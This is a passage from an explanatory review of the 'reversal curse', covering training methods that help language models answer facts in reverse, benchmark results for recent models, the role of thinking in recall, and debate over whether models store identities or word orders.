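The forward fact requires the 1, and g is the strength of the reverse link. The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |g|, so the cheapest choice is g = 0, and the model learns no reverse link. The bridge sentences require Alice to lead to Alice and Bob to Bob, which turns both zeros into ones. For g between 0 and 1, the norm is then

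√((1 − g)² + 4)

This is about 2.24 when g = 0 and 2 when g = 1, because four equal entries form a single pattern, while three ones and a zero need two patterns. The model learns the reverse link because leaving it out would make the matrix more complicated.

The negative result of Zhu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because their model adjusts one combined table directly and so has no such bias toward shared patterns. But the positive theorem needs strong assumptions. Attention must always give the entity and the relation equal weight, and the best solution must be unique. Most importantly, the vector for "wife" must be exactly the negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for "name" must be zero. This builds into the model, before training, the fact that one relation undoes the other. Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that word vectors often capture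 relations as directions, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". In their test with ten pairs, a one-layer model trained with the bridge got every reversal right.

### One hundred invented couples

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They paired ordinary names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned the model on three kinds of question with answers:

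- "The name of Alice's husband is?", answered "Bob" (six copies)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", answered "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", answered "Bob"

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" Accuracy was near 0% for a model trained only on the forward facts and about 50% for one trained with the added sentences. Picking one of the 100 wives at random would give 1%. A similar experiment with parents and children gave about the same result.

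The result depended on the wording. When the researchers replaced the sentence about Alice's husband with the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse. The theory treats the two wordings as equivalent, so it doesn't explain this difference. Repetition also mattered, and six copies of each forward fact worked best among the numbers they tried.

Part of the difficulty is that the model can learn to copy a name instead of making the inference. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer repeats the name that follows "the wife of". A model that learns to copy this name will get the sentence right, but will also say that the wife of Bob is Bob. Ma and colleagues found that within a few training steps, the model gave the copied answer almost every time. The rate fell to around 10% by about step 200, then slowly rose again. With the plain wording,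 it ended at around 60%. The researchers couldn't eliminate the copying and think it explains the gap between 50% and 100%.

The result also depends heavily on the length of the names. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number such as "34", about 50% for two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". Most real full names are longer than three tokens, and a description such as "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" is much longer.

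Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also had a large effect. It favours a small nuclear norm, so the theory predicts that it will help. Accuracy rose from 12% at a setting of 0.15 to a peak of 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45. The researchers also searched for the best learning rate and kept all the sentences about each couple in the same batch. The 50% figure is therefore the method's result with careful tuning on short names.

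### How much the bridge gives away

Ma and colleagues say that their bridge contains no information about the reverse facts. In one sense this is right, because anyone could write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" without knowing that Alice married Bob, and no training example puts Bob's name before hers.

But the bridge sentence does much more than "The name of Alice is Alice". It trains the model to predict Alice's name in answer to a question about the wife of "Alice's husband", and the six copies of the forward fact teach the model that "Alice's husband" is Bob. If the model comes to represent "Alice's husband" and Bob similarly, the bridge sentence trains it on something very close to the reverse fact.

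The researchers' analysis supports this reading. They prove that their task is equivalent to the one Huang and colleagues studied, in which people who share a city also share a language. In their task, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name. The model learns in training who the wife of Alice's husband is, and has to extend that answer to Bob.

The working version supplies the inverse relation and makes Alice a target in answer to it, but the model still has to connect her with Bob. Making her a target isn't enough, since the plain wording does that too and fails. Connecting her with Bob is a real inference, and more than a model does when it trains on reversed text. But it doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule, because every couple in the test had its own bridge sentence. A better test would omit that sentence for some couples and check whether the model could reverse those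 too.

The practical case for the method is weak. To write the bridge sentence, a developer has to know that the inverse of "husband" is "wife". A developer who knows that and has the forward fact can write "Bob's wife is Alice" directly.

### Results and costs compared

The results in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The methods differ most in what the model has to predict the first entity from, which the last column shows. Reversed and reordered text puts the second entity before the first, as a reverse question does. Masked training relies on shared weights to carry the prediction to a new position, and the bridge relies on the model recognizing that two descriptions refer to the same person.

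| Change to training | Results in the reverse direction | Main cost | When the model must predict the first entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse training (Golovneva and colleagues) | 99.0% of names and 70.0% of descriptions for invented celebrities | Twice as much training text | After the second entity, in reversed text |
| Permutation training (Guo and colleagues) | 100% of names for invented celebrities, 87% on instructions | A second model must split every sentence | After the second entity, in some of the reordered sentences |
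| Deductive closure training (Akyürek and colleagues) | Gains of 3% to 26% across three tests, including one of reversal | Writing and checking new text for each fact | After the second entity, if the model writes such a sentence |
| Any-order training (Kitouni and colleagues) | 68% of full names from a birth date | Many more passes through the data | Whenever it is hidden, in its original position |
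| Masked diffusion (Jeon and colleagues) | 35.0% to 81.5% on real facts | A different kind of model, with lower forward accuracy | Whenever it is hidden, in its original position |
| Identity bridge (Ma and colleagues) | About 50% for two-token names, 10% for three-token names | Eight training examples per couple and careful tuning | After a description of the second entity that contains the first |

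## How much of the failure remains in the strongest models?

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son was. Berglund and colleagues tested how common such failures were without fine-tuning the model. They asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named 79% of the parents, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

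These two percentages understate the drop. The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction, so accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%. The scoring was also generous. Since a parent may have several children, the researchers asked each reverse question ten times and required only one correct answer.

### Other explanations for the celebrity result

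Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Evans's explanation that the data probably describes Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother much more often than it describes Cruise as her son. If so, GPT-4 may have answered the 33% correctly without reversing anything, because its training data stated those facts with the parent first.

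The prompt told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" when it had no answer, so some of the failures may have been refusals. But refusals can't explain the whole gap, because Llama-1 models, which weren't trained to withhold personal information, were also much better at naming parents than children.

The reverse question is also harder for reasons unrelated to word order. The actress Jennifer Lawrence is famous, but many people share the name of her mother, Karen Lawrence. Someone who knows both names might still not realize which Karen Lawrence the question is about, so people would probably do worse in this direction too. The experiments with invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person.

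Finally, Berglund and colleagues note that wording the prompt slightly differently could raise accuracy. So the celebrity test is good evidence that GPT-4 often failed in practice, but weak evidence about how much of the failure came from the reversal curse.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research, has the most detailed results for recent models. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't produce when asked. Both lead to wrong answers on an ordinary test.

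One of the facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to it, three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money appears before Paterson in the text, so asking for the bassist is the forward question and asking for the band is the reverse question.

To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues gave the model the article's text up to the word before Paterson's name and asked it to continue. They also tried the same text with a question at the end. To test recall, they asked two forward and two reverse questions without the article, in different wordings. Each model answered everything eight times, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers. The score for a question was

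grade = correct / (correct + incorrect)

with vague answers and refusals left out. A model passed if its grade was above 0.5. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

The researchers measured recall with and without thinking, meaning text that the model writes before its answer. Google and OpenAI trained the Gemini and GPT-5 models to do this. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, for a chain of thought. They always measured encoding without thinking, so a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

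| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

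The last two columns together give the share of facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking. This was about 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%, but its later range of 26–34% fits these figures better.) GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both encoding and recall.

Larger models mainly did better at encoding facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%. But the share it had encoded and couldn't recall rose, because the larger model had encoded more facts that it could then fail to recall.

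These figures use a strict standard of knowledge. If GPT-5 names the bassist every time but fails on one wording of the reverse question, the fact counts as unknown. Failures in the reverse direction were the most common kind in the larger models. For 40–50% of the facts counted as unknown, the models failed only on reverse questions, and for another 15–30% they failed in both directions.

### Reverse questions and rare facts

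Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, but reversing it lowered recall in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Recall was also lower for rare facts, with rarity measured by Wikipedia page views. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a difference of five points. The difference in recall was more than four times as large.

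The next table shows what share of its encoded facts each model recalled. The last column also includes facts that the model recalled only with thinking.

| Model | Questions | Without thinking | After adding thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Forward | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5 | Reverse | 74% | about 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |

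Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from nine points to two. The last column slightly overstates performance with thinking on, because it counts facts that the model recalled either with or without thinking, and thinking sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Looking only at encoded facts could exaggerate the gap, because the encoding tasks have the same answers as the forward questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places. Reverse questions were still harder than forward ones.

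When the models had to choose among four bands, however, they did about as well on the reverse questions as on the corresponding forward ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question about Paterson's band contains both names, as a yes-or-no question does, so the model needs only the forward fact, from the band to the bassist, to recognize the match. The encoding tasks also run in that direction. A model that had stored the fact only in that direction could therefore pass the encoding test, answer the multiple-choice question and still fail to name the band.

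### How thinking helps

Thinking has an obvious use on two-hop questions, where the model can write down the bridge entity. It is less clear why it should help with a single fact. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The model's answers become more varied, so at least one of the eight is more likely to be right.
- The model infers the answer from other facts it has stored.
- The model finds it easier to recall the fact itself.

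More varied answers should produce occasional successes, but not consistent ones. In the models trained to think, thinking also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time, so variety can't be the main cause of the improvement. It may be in the Gemma models, which found more right answers with a chain of thought but gave them less consistently.

The evidence that the models aren't inferring the answers is weaker. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This gap suggests recall, because a model that inferred an answer from other facts shouldn't need to have encoded the answer itself. But a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer recall because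 it is the simpler explanation for questions about a single fact.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how thinking could aid recall in three models, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent. Thinking helped all three models, but it didn't clearly help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

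Part of the benefit of thinking did not depend on what the model wrote. It remained when Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
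| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the extra length mattered. A likely reason is that each additional token gives the network more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the thinking also mattered, especially when Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of many attempts was right. They extracted the facts a model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of similar length. In one example, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but could once it had a list of the first nine. The list probably helped because it led up to the answer in a familiar order.

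Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for some of this difference, since they lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Models may also use thinking poorly by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall.

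### Proposing and checking answers

A model can also answer a reverse question by turning it into several forward ones. It can list bands that Paterson might have belonged to, then check who played bass in each. This would work only if the model had encoded the forward fact, and it could produce the right answer consistently. The results would therefore look much like the pattern that Calderon and colleagues attribute to easier recall, and neither Google paper separates this strategy from recall.

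Chaudhry and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Flash do this with invented celebrities, and they also tested it on facts about categories, such as which animals are mammals. Thinking helped a lot when the model could work out the reversed fact from other facts it had learned. In strict reversals, where it had no other facts to work from, the model still did much worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

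Thinking had one clear advantage over adding generated reversals to the training data. A model trained to think about one set of facts also did better on a second set that it had learned but never practised reasoning about, whereas the generated reversals helped only with the facts they covered.

Most Wikipedia facts resemble the easier kind of reversal, because a large model has learned many other facts about the same people and places. The two-point gap that remained after GPT-5 used thinking may therefore reflect how well the model can work around a missing link, so it doesn't show that the link exists.

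### Wide coverage or better generalization?

Even the nine-point gap without thinking may be a poor measure of GPT-5's ability to reverse a fact. Calderon and colleagues defined the forward direction by the order of names in a single article. An article about Paterson might name him before Love and Money, the same order as the "reverse" question, so GPT-5 could have learned both orders separately.

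The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this explanation. It was the only model that did no worse on reverse questions about Wikipedia facts than on forward ones. But when it answered without thinking, it failed to reverse the invented facts that Chaudhry and colleagues had fine-tuned it on. Short fine-tuning is probably not the reason, because small models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch also failed. The simplest explanation is that Gemini's training data included many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders.

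The gap for rare facts fits this explanation too. A fact that appears on many pages is more likely to appear in both orders, and a model needs both orders to pass all four questions. But Calderon and colleagues report the effects of popularity and direction separately. A more direct test would be to check whether the gap between forward and reverse questions is larger for rare facts.

Some of the reverse questions also contain extra clues. Many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so the question whose answer is *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could recall the film from her name without reversing the fact about the festival. Similarly, the question about Paterson's band mentions Friends Again, whose former members formed the band. These clues make the questions fair by leaving each with only one right answer, but they also make them weaker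 tests of reversal.

Wide training coverage is still useful. If GPT-5's training data states a fact in both orders, the model will usually answer correctly whichever order the question uses. The remaining failures should mostly involve obscure or recent facts, and private documents that a company has used to fine-tune a model. Coverage helps less with two-hop questions because few documents state any particular combination of facts, and large open models still often get these questions wrong.

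### Testing newer models

The Tom Cruise question is no longer a good test of whether a model can make the inference. *Exercise*, part of an online programming course from Zero To Mastery, notes that newer models usually answer it correctly and asks students to consider when the models' training data ends. Berglund and colleagues' paper made the example famous, so later training data probably contains many statements that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

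*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, an online guide, recommends using less famous celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', since a shared surname would help the model guess. The tester first checks that the model can name the celebrity's parent, then starts a new conversation and asks for the name of that parent's child. The child's name must not appear in the second conversation, or the model could read it from the prompt. To test direct recall, the tester should also turn off web search and thinking.

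GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 appear to be the newest frontier models with published results on either the celebrity test or the Wikipedia test. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing newer models, because Calderon and colleagues put the price of running their full test on a frontier model at about $500. But a newer model could score better on the same questions because it had wider training data. To find out whether it can reverse facts, researchers would also need to train it on invented facts in one order, which requires access to fine-tuning.

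## Has the model learned an order of words or an identity?

Models trained with masking can often name Daphne Barrington when given her film, even though every training sentence about her put her name first. A model that does this may have learned that Barrington and the director of *A Journey Through Time* are the same person. Or it may have learned separately to produce the film after the name and the name after the film. Either would lead to correct answers in both directions, so we can't tell from those answers which one the model learned.

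### Two hypotheses

If a model has learned an order of words, its weights store the link from name to description separately from the link from description to name, and training can create one without the other. Learning an identity would mean that the name and the description both lead to a single stored item, which holds whatever the model has learned about Barrington.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about new facts. Suppose the model later trains on "Daphne Barrington was born in Lisbon", and someone asks where the director of *A Journey Through Time* was born. If the model stores the name and the description as a single item, it can answer as soon as it has learned Barrington's birthplace. If it stores them separately, it has to get from the description to Barrington and then from Barrington to Lisbon. This is a two-hop question whose first step reverses the order in the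 training text.

| Test | Separate entries | One stored item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the reverse question after training in one order | Fails | Succeeds |
| Teach a fact under the name and ask for it under the description | Fails, or succeeds only by chaining entries | Succeeds about as often as under the name |
| Compare internal vectors for a fact and its reverse | No closer than for unrelated facts | Closer than for unrelated facts |

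A model could also fall between these two, storing each fact in one direction and having a general operation for reversing it. If so, that operation should look similar inside the model whichever fact it reverses.

Ordinary next-token training fails the first test. The harder cases are models that do answer in both directions.

### Inside models that can reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined two kinds of training that produce reversals. One was masked training of the kind used for BERT, and the other trained an ordinary left-to-right model on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words hidden, so the model learned to restore the missing words when generating the complete sentence. Most facts appeared in training in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one, and the models had to produce the entity that came first. The last column shows the results when training never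 hid that entity.

| Test | Masked training | Masked copy before the sentence | Either method, first entity never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the models in the first row from scratch. For the other two rows, they fine-tuned BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B, which differ in size and design, so the gap between the columns may not be due to the training method.

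After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models made the valid reversal, that glon are less dangerous than femp, but never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They had therefore learned more than that the two words go together, and they behaved as a model that understood the relation would.

Their internal vectors look less like understanding. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the vectors in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered. Averaged over 20 facts, the vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse under both methods. But the answer to the forward question is glon and the answer to the reverse question is femp, so the vectors should differ somewhat even if the model uses a single record, which weakens the evidence for separate entries.

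A second test looked for a general reversing operation. The researchers took the vector for each fact and subtracted the vector for its reverse and, separately, the vector for some other fact. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversing a fact always moved the vector in roughly the same direction, the classifier would learn to recognise that direction. With the masked-copy method, it couldn't distinguish reversals from changes to unrelated facts. With masked training, it mostly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same entity. (The paper is inconsistent about which method groups facts more strongly by entity, so that detail may be unreliable.) The result counts against a simple reversing operation, although a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated, nonlinear one.

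Another experiment suggests that these models learn each prediction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on forward facts but never hid the second entity, so the model saw it in every training step and used it to predict the hidden words. The model scored 0% when asked to produce that entity, even though the question kept the original order. If training had built up a single record of each fact, the model should have been able to recall some of the entities it had seen.

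One would also expect two entries from Jeon and colleagues' account of masked diffusion models, because their table of links between tokens has a separate score for each direction. Hiding each word in turn trains both scores.

Some researchers have tried to get a model to store an identity instead. They conjecture that transformers represent an entity differently as the subject of a fact and as its object, and so don't connect the two. They report that a model based on JEPA, an architecture that learns to predict internal representations, reverses facts without reversed text or access to later words. They also report that the model could then chain stored facts to solve large arithmetic problems. Using a fact in further reasoning is closer to what the identity hypothesis predicts than answering the reverse question is. But the problems were artificial, and this doesn't show that a general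 language model trained the same way would learn identities from ordinary text.

### Choosing the name from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that ordinary models grasp the identity and only have trouble recalling it. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from 2023 and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for questions that describe a person and ask for the name. The open-question scores measure how many of the right words the answer contained.

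| Model | Name first in training: open question | Name first: four options | Description first in training: open question | Description first: four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.2 | 70.3% | 91.0 | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 78.3% | 86.1 | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 75.4% | 94.2 | 22.3% |

In the first pair of columns, the reversal curse disappears when the name is among the options. The second pair is for models that had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne and could say so when asked. But when they had to choose between his name and three others, they did only about as well as guessing (25%).

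To find out why, Lin and colleagues had the models write down the most relevant fact they recalled before choosing an answer. Most of these facts began with a name, even when the question gave a description. In one case, a model falsely recalled that Xavier Pendleton composed *Abyssal Melodies* and chose him. It seems to have started from a name among the answer choices and made up a match, because training had never taught it to go from a name to this kind of description. By one measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affected the answer, names also had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

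This habit would also explain the successes, such as those on Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice test. If the name came before the description in training, the model can recall the description for each name on the list, using the two in the order it learned them.

Lin and colleagues consider the objection that a model could pick the right name because it occurred near the description in training. They reply that this would have helped equally with both sets of celebrities, but the model did not do equally well on both. That is a good reply, but the same result also counts against their conclusion. If Hawthorne's name and his description led to one stored item, the model could have started from either, and the order of the training sentence wouldn't have mattered.

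Even after 20 passes through the data instead of three, the models still did about as well as guessing on the description-first facts. Training on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities, who were also described before they were named, helped only with those celebrities.

### The same fact in other words

A model that has learned an order of words may also depend on the exact wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on sentences about invented countries and capitals, such as "The capital of X is Y." The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", as in a list, it scored 0.0%, although the country still came before the capital.

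Accuracy depended most on how many of the last words before the answer matched the training sentence. Across 16 ways of asking, it was 2% when only the final word matched, and 42%, 59% and 97% when the final two, three and four words matched. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the question did not change which ways of asking worked.

Unlike reversal, this failure has a remedy that carries over to new facts. The researchers first trained some models on other facts, written in several forms that included neither of the two in the table. They then trained all the models on the 1,000 target facts in the same way, using only plain statements.

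| Earlier training | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other capitals, statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Other capitals, five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Even false facts helped, so the earlier training largely taught the models how to answer a kind of request. But accuracy on "X's capital is", which shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any of the earlier forms, rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

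Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal vector just before the answer. When they took this vector from a prompt that worked, "The capital of X is", and inserted it into the model's processing of the list prompt, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so the vector was not supplying the answer. Inserting the list prompt's vector into the working prompt lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. The capital was stored in the weights, but the list prompt put the model in a state where it couldn't retrieve it.

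The state also mattered during learning. While the model trained on plain statements, the researchers shifted this vector towards the one for a different form. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, even though they did not shift the vector at test time. A random shift raised accuracy only to 10.0%.

Every prompt in the experiment gave the country and asked for the capital, so it doesn't show that the reverse of a fact is also in the weights and needs only the right internal state. A model that has practised several forms of request can use new ones on facts it has seen only as statements, but Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues found that practice at reversing 99% of relations didn't help with the other 1%. Part of this contrast may be because their model was trained from scratch, while Pythia was already pretrained.

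Models also differ in how literally they learn. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a somewhat larger model, answered the list prompt correctly 60.3% of the time without any intervention. Its training data probably included more text in that format.

### The same fact in another language

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, studied when a model that learns a fact in one language can use it in another. They trained transformers with about two million parameters on facts about when and where invented people were born and died. The two "languages" were different sets of sentence templates, with names, cities and years spelled the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one.

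All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The difference depended on whether a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X and Y are the sets of sentences that state a fact in the first and second language, and sim is the average similarity of the model's vectors for them. A score near 1 means that translating a sentence changes its vector about as little as rewording it in the same language. Across training runs, the correlation between this score and accuracy in the other language was above 0.95.

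Two properties of the data pushed models towards separate representations. The first was how well the language of a text predicted the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can lower its loss early in training by using the language as a clue, before it has learned any individual facts. The researchers tested this by adding the same number of new facts in two ways. Accuracy in the other language was consistently worst when the additions made the most common answers in each language even more common there, and it improved when they evened out the frequencies. The second property was how easy the language was to recognise. Facts transferred better in models that read single characters, which had to combine many tokens to identify the language. Writing one of the languages in capitals made it easier to recognise and reversed some of the improvement.

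Next-token training sometimes produces something close to a single stored item that the model can retrieve from two different texts. When 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, one model transferred the rest perfectly. But ten times as much training didn't help when the data favoured keeping the languages separate.

Reversal probably differs from both of these cases because it exchanges the cue and the answer. A question about the capital of X gives the country and asks for the city, whether it comes as a list or a sentence, in English or in Greek. If the model turns all these questions into similar internal vectors, one entry can answer all of them. A question that gives the city and asks for the country needs a different output, so making the vectors for the forward questions more alike doesn't help. A model can therefore store a fact in a fairly abstract form, independent of any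 particular wording or language, and still be able to use it in only one direction. Such a model has learned a one-way link from one entity to another, which "an order of words" describes too crudely.

### The identity function

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related criticism of neural networks long before large language models existed. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) observed that people apply general rules to things they have never met. For example, people who are told "if glork then frum" and "glork" infer "frum". He argued that the popular networks of the time couldn't do the same because it would require generalizing outside the space of their training examples. He suggested that an architecture that manipulates symbols might avoid the problem.

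In Marcus's best-known test, the rule is to copy the input. A network trains on even numbers in binary, so that 0110 gives 0110 and 1010 gives 1010, and is then tested on 1111. Marcus (2003) notes in *The Algebraic Mind* that the answer 1110 is consistent with the training data, since every output ended in 0. Some networks give this answer, though few people would.

The reason is easy to see in a network with one layer of weights. Each training step changes the weight from input digit i to output digit j by

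change in weight = learning rate × (target for j − output for j) × input i

The last input digit is 0 in every even number, so this product is always zero and the weights leading from that digit never change. The network still learns that the last output should be 0. The lookup table of bigram scores fails to learn the reverse of a fact for the same reason, which is that no training example uses the weights needed to answer the new question.

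*The Algebraic Mind* grew out of this argument, and *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates the book's claims. One is that minds represent relationships between variables and apply them freely to new instances, which the standard networks don't naturally do. Another is that minds represent individuals, such as Felix the cat, separately from kinds, such as cats. The second claim is close to the identity hypothesis, since a separate record of Felix could hold facts learned under any of his names.

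Several replies accept the failure but disagree about its cause. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), a single-layer network failed the copying task, but a convolutional network succeeded. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so what it had learned about copying the other digits also applied to the last one. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) studied a similar rule, that a two-letter word is good if its letters match. If Y and Z never occur in training and each letter has its own input, swapping Y and Z in the second position doesn't change the training data, so the network has no basis for preferring YY to YZ. The paper found that when letters share features, a network can partly extend the rule to new letters.

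*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that people succeed because identity stands out to them, whereas a fully connected network treats it as just one mapping among many. This makes sense for many tasks, such as labelling images of digits, where there is no identity function to learn. According to all three replies, the outcome depends on how a network shares its weights and represents its inputs, much as reversal depended on whether a model used separate scores or shared vectors.

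When the reversal curse became known in 2023, Marcus wrote that it vindicated his argument that systems without explicit variables can't extrapolate beyond their training examples, and that no training set covers everything. He also thought it illustrated Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism that a mind able to understand a in relation to b should also be able to understand b in relation to a. That comparison is loose, because being able to understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" is different from inferring one sentence from another. GPT-3 understood the reversed questions well enough to answer them when the facts were in its prompt.

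The same result is a problem for the stronger version of Marcus's claim, because GPT-3 couldn't have learned the invented names as special cases. Attention lets a transformer treat any name in the text somewhat like the value of a variable. Marcus knew about the result and described it as the model matching a template. He worried that the model couldn't apply the abstraction elsewhere, and that criticism still stands, since transformers seem to have no comparable mechanism for facts stored in their weights. He also calls these models "pointillistic" because their answers depend on the exact details of the question and the training set. The failures that Jang and colleagues found with a slightly different prompt fit that description well.

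Marcus concluded that the field needed new mechanisms or different approaches. A commenter on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, a post introducing the original paper, argued against this, noting that bidirectional models and models trained on reversed text do better. These models are still neural networks without explicit symbols. But if they succeed by storing a second entry for the reverse, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest, they avoid the wrong answers without learning the general rule Marcus was asking about.

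### People and monkeys

In the post that introduced their paper, Berglund and colleagues ask whether people suffer from some form of the reversal curse. People have trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, which shows that human memory is also sensitive to order, so difficulty with recall doesn't prove that a learner has no concept of identity. But the order of the alphabet isn't an identity, so people who struggle to reverse it haven't missed an inference. Someone who knows that Tereshkova was the first woman in space but denies that the first woman in space was Tereshkova has misunderstood the identity.

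Marcus rejects the comparison with people for another reason. He writes that computers should make the best use of their information regardless of human limits, and that nobody would excuse a calculator for being slow at hard sums because people are. That is a fair standard for a product, but it doesn't help us work out what a failure shows about how a system stores facts, which is the purpose of the comparison.

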